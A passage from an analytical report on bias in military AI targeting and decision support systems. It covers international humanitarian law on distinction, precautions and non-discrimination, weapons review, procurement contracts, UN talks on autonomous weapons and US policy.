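This error bears on the principle of distinction and the duty to verify targets. SIPRI's report concludes that a user breaches the duty to take precautions, rather than the principle of distinction, by acting on a decision support system's false output without considering possible bias or checking further. But the report's summary states that such misidentifications could violate both. The narrower conclusion is easier to defend for honest mistakes, because an officer who mistakes a farm lorry for an army truck does not mean to attack civilians.

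The choice of rule affects what an accuser has to prove. SIPRI argues that negligently failing to take reasonable steps can breach the duty of precautions, even if nobody intended the harm. An accusation of a war crime normally requires more than negligence, so it mattered that the UN mission on the Minab school strike found that the Americans knew of a substantial risk.

One workshop case involved a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before diving at a target. Its developers had trained it to attack people but to hold fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures. Developers would struggle to fix this with more data, because surrender is rare and few datasets contain enough examples. A soldier with a broken arm might also be unable to make the gesture. The participants broadly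 agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local forms of surrender could not lawfully attack people, and some doubted that any autonomous weapon should do so.

Software can also make the opposite error and mistake a disabled person's harmless behaviour for a threat. A deaf person may not respond to a shouted order, and someone with a psychosocial or intellectual impairment may shout at soldiers. If the training data include few such people, a system that looks for threatening behaviour may classify both as hostile.

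The participants also compared a weapons store, which is a military objective by nature, with a temporary command centre, which is one only by use, since the same rooms could have housed a school a month earlier. The imagined software identified both by shape, layout, architectural style and building materials, proxies that can fail in any region where people build differently. The command centre was the harder case because the software also had to interpret people's movements around it, and could mistake worshippers for headquarters staff. This case supports SIPRI's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, although architectural bias could still cause errors in identifying weapons stores.

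### A civilian whom the system does not detect

If a system misses a civilian, the attacker underestimates the harm, which raises issues of proportionality and constant care. The workshop considered a battle management system that estimated how many civilians were near a target and recommended a weapon based on its blast radius, angle of attack and payload. An undercount could make an excessive attack look proportionate. It could also lead the system to recommend a larger bomb than it would with an accurate count, which bears on the duty to choose weapons that limit harm.

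Phone activity is a risky basis for such a count because it misses people without phones and, in a war, people whose network or electricity has failed. An officer who assumes that a district with no phone activity is empty is therefore relying on a proxy that becomes less reliable as the fighting gets worse.

Data from before a war can mislead. According to SIPRI, disability rises from about 16 per cent of the population in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in conflict. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of people without disabilities and 70 per cent of people with them. These rates are invented, and the gap is probably too wide for an aerial camera, since many disabilities are invisible from above. The table applies the rates to a district of 1,000 civilians.

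| Share with disabilities | Civilians detected | Civilians missed | People with disabilities among those missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 868 | 132 | 48 (36%) |
| 30% | 840 | 160 | 90 (56%) |

An analyst who knew the system's peacetime performance would correct the new count of 840 by dividing it by 0.868. The resulting estimate of 968 civilians is only 3 per cent too low, an error that would seldom change a judgement about proportionality, which weighs total expected harm against military advantage. But people with disabilities, who are 30 per cent of the population, make up more than half of those the system misses. The proportionality rule barely addresses this disparity, so any legal objection must rest on the duty of constant care or a ban on discrimination. SIPRI argues that constant care requires armies to take account of the whole population's diversity, and that leaving a group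 out of the data would itself show a failure to take precautions.

### How much freedom armies have in describing a target

A target profile is the set of features that a system treats as signs of a lawful target. Some experts SIPRI consulted think that distinction requires an individual judgement in context, which a very general profile cannot provide. On this view, age, sex or a habit of using prepaid phones is too little evidence about any one person. Others reply that the law gives armies broad discretion over profiles and does not explicitly forbid using identity markers to recognise combatants in wars between states.

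The second group has a point about conventional armies, since soldiers have always relied on uniforms, a very general marker, without investigating each person who wears one. The argument is much weaker in a civil war, where lawful targeting depends on a person's conduct or function, which a profile can only infer from something else. SIPRI holds that stereotypes are unlikely to be enough by themselves, and that an army has no discretion to use an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors.

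The law of armed conflict doesn't specify how many errors are too many. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't express doubt as a percentage. A detector whose flags are correct only 8 per cent of the time, as on the road with few military vehicles, clearly cannot verify a target by itself. The answer is less clear at 90 per cent, the rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, and depends largely on what other evidence a reviewer could feasibly obtain. SIPRI lists the required standard of certainty among the questions that AI raises.

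### Whether the ban on discrimination covers attacks

The prohibition of adverse distinction is the rule that comes closest to addressing bias. It forbids parties to a conflict from treating people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex, opinion, birth or similar criteria. Under the test that SIPRI borrows from human rights law, a distinction is unlawful if it puts someone at a disadvantage compared with others in a relevantly similar situation, is based on an identifiable characteristic, and has no objective and reasonable justification. The ban can also cover indirect discrimination, such as serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules.

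Everyone accepts that the rule against adverse distinction protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but there is disagreement about whether it also applies to attacks. Those who would extend it to attacks, including some states, rely on a customary rule against adverse distinction in applying the law of armed conflict as a whole. SIPRI cites a Canadian manual of 1999 and a French one of 2001 among the military manuals that recognise a ban on adverse distinction. But the part of Additional Protocol I on methods and means of warfare contains no explicit ban, and few states have said that they consider themselves bound by one when they choose targets.

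The pedestrian detectors that missed 44 per cent of children and 24 per cent of adults illustrate how an extension would apply. The children are at a disadvantage compared with adults in a similar situation, and age could count as a similar criterion. The remaining question would be whether the army could justify the difference. It could argue that small figures are harder for any camera to detect, which is a physical limit rather than a choice. That defence would be weak if the army had never added children to its training data or could have flown the camera lower.

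SIPRI suggests that the dispute may matter less than it seems, because constant care arguably already obliges armies to prevent discriminatory effects. This is probably true when a group is missing from the data altogether. An explicit ban would add more in cases like the one in the table, where the total count is nearly right but most of the people left out belong to one group. A ban would give that group grounds for complaint regardless of the size of the overall error.

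### When an army should have foreseen the error

Proportionality depends on what an attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so unforeseen harm is not automatically a breach. Much then depends on whether somebody should have known that the target classification was biased. Bruun and Bo argue that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice, because the law already requires active steps to minimise civilian harm.

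Some biases are easy to foresee. Published tests have shown since 2019 that detectors miss children more often than adults, so an army that uses similar software to look for bystanders should expect the same bias. If +972 Magazine is right that the Israeli army declared neighbourhoods empty with an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate, the resulting errors were clearly foreseeable. Other failures are harder to predict. Two copies of a network with the same test score can behave differently on images from a new camera, and a developer who trains a general-purpose model for civilian customers may not know which war an army will use it in.

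The duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but a commander may know nothing about the training images. SIPRI argues that due diligence starts earlier, with the people who choose the data and the proxies, and that relying only on data from Western media could be negligent. It acknowledges that what due diligence requires of states is partly disputed. Without some such duty, an army could avoid blame by not testing, because it would have no results showing a problem. A negligence standard largely prevents this because it also covers what the army would have learned from a reasonable test. The standard does not specify how many civilians from each group such a test must include.

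### Comparing software with human judgement

Defenders of military AI object that this discussion compares software with perfection rather than with the alternative, a tired analyst. SIPRI notes the view that decision support could help with assessments of proportionality, and cites two articles by Palantir, which sells such software. The argument may still be right, because people also misidentify targets. Australian cadets would have shot about two in three people holding an unusually shaped camera, and the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a system that had correctly identified an airliner. Developers can also test software on thousands of labelled cases and correct it, which is much harder to do with an officer's prejudices. If a detector finds bystanders whom analysts overlook, using it could count as a feasible precaution.

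Acheson (2025) rejects this case in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*. Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, told a UN side event that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. Small groups of programmers, following instructions from even fewer decision-makers, build their assumptions into systems that affect very large numbers of people. Acheson also points out that the bias might be deliberate, since an army could program a weapon to attack people with certain markers. Acheson sees no evidence of benefits so far, "just assertions", and wants states to stop integrating AI into their armed forces.

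Software could plausibly amplify bias. An analyst who wrongly suspects rescue workers can misjudge only the files they review, while software with the same fault can misjudge every rescue worker in a territory on the same day. Bruun and Bo add that speed leaves users less time to notice errors. But Acheson's examples do not measure how much software amplifies bias. Errors by civilian face recognition show that software can be biased, but not that it is more biased than the people it replaces. American "signature strikes", in which forces attacked people because of observed patterns of behaviour, are a warning about algorithms, but they also show that human commanders accepted crude profiles.

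Acheson argues more convincingly that evidence of benefits is missing. The Somalia records show no fall in civilian harm after Maven arrived, and the Israeli military claims that such tools reduce mistakes but gives no error rate. Researchers could settle the argument only by giving the same files to analysts with and without the software and comparing their errors for each group of civilians. Even if the software reduced errors on average, an army would still have to verify each target, because the duty applies to every attack.

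### Reviewing a weapon whose context changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. SIPRI considers this review a good time to look for bias, for example by comparing outputs across demographic groups and checking that the training data cover several contexts.

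The Protocol's weapons review procedure suits conventional weapons such as rifles better than classifiers. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the Protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods". The rule may not cover software that only recommends targets, or later updates to a program whose first version lawyers reviewed. It also binds only states that are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, although the United States reviews weapons under its own rules.

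Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This would cover a model that engineers retrained overnight, as they did with Maven's in 2022. Read literally, it would not cover drift or context transfer, because in both cases the weapon stays the same while its surroundings change. Other clauses partly fill this gap by calling for realistic tests in different circumstances, limiting the types of target, duration and geographical area of an operation, and prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would be simpler to approve each weapon only for a named theatre and period, so that moving it or reaching the end of the period triggered a new review.

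### What a buyer can put in a contract

An army has leverage during procurement that it loses once a system is in service. Nearly all of the national and international policies that Goussac and Boulanin compare include a principle on equitable outcomes or mitigation of bias, but none specifies which kinds of bias it covers. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish requirements that suppliers can test, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols, and that buyers keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims. For the truck detector, a contract could set a maximum false-positive rate for each common type of civilian vehicle in each intended region. The contract would also have to name those regions, which would help determine later whether a failure was the developer's fault or the commander's.

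Governments and suppliers are likely to disagree over access to training data. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without such access, but SIPRI could not say whether other governments agree. Companies often treat their data as trade secrets, and even a willing supplier of a commercial language model may be unable to trace all of its training data.

Militaries do not always test for bias, even where policy mentions it. Britain's "AI Model Arena", a pilot that the Ministry of Defence launched in November 2025, assesses models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The list does not mention differences between groups of people, although a tester could include them under performance. Short deadlines add to the problem. Britain now wants digital programmes to deliver within three years, and the American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of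 autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States first discussed bias at length in the UN expert group in March 2024, when several submitted a working paper, "Addressing bias in autonomous weapons". SIPRI names nine sponsors: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, listed six of these a week after the session, while Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, counted ten states that August. Perhaps others joined later. The sponsors were concerned that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities. Bode, who called the debate the group's most substantive yet on the subject, argued that technical fixes would not be enough because the problem is also social. Ireland wanted a future framework to include positive obligations on bias.

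The group's later draft was weaker, saying only that states "should" prevent and mitigate unintended bias as far as possible. Human Rights Watch (2026) still urged states in September to keep the references to bias. The group then adopted its final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

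Support for a treaty had meanwhile grown. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaign group's account of the March session, reports that more than 70 states wanted to start negotiations based on the draft. Before the review conference in November, seven countries proposed that it launch negotiations. SIPRI lists five of the seven as sponsors of the paper on bias. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules. Any single country can block a decision in this forum. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty might leave out the decision support systems involved in most of the reported cases.

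### American policy on unintended bias

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "equitable", commits the department to taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to comply with these principles and to undergo rigorous verification and realistic testing. A 2022 implementation plan also called for standard contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies. Goussac and Boulanin still treated these documents as the department's guidance in February 2026.

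US government priorities for AI have changed. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with possible exceptions for national security systems. The order treats some efforts to correct for race or sex as a source of distortion. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Secretary of War told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. At the UN talks two months later, according to Varella, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

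Neither the order nor the memorandum forbids engineers from checking whether a detector misses children more often than adults. Such a check measures accuracy, which both documents favour. But officials may see any comparison between groups as the kind of social concern they have orders to avoid, or may skip it to save time. The 2020 principle does little to prevent this, because it doesn't name any groups to test or set a maximum error rate.
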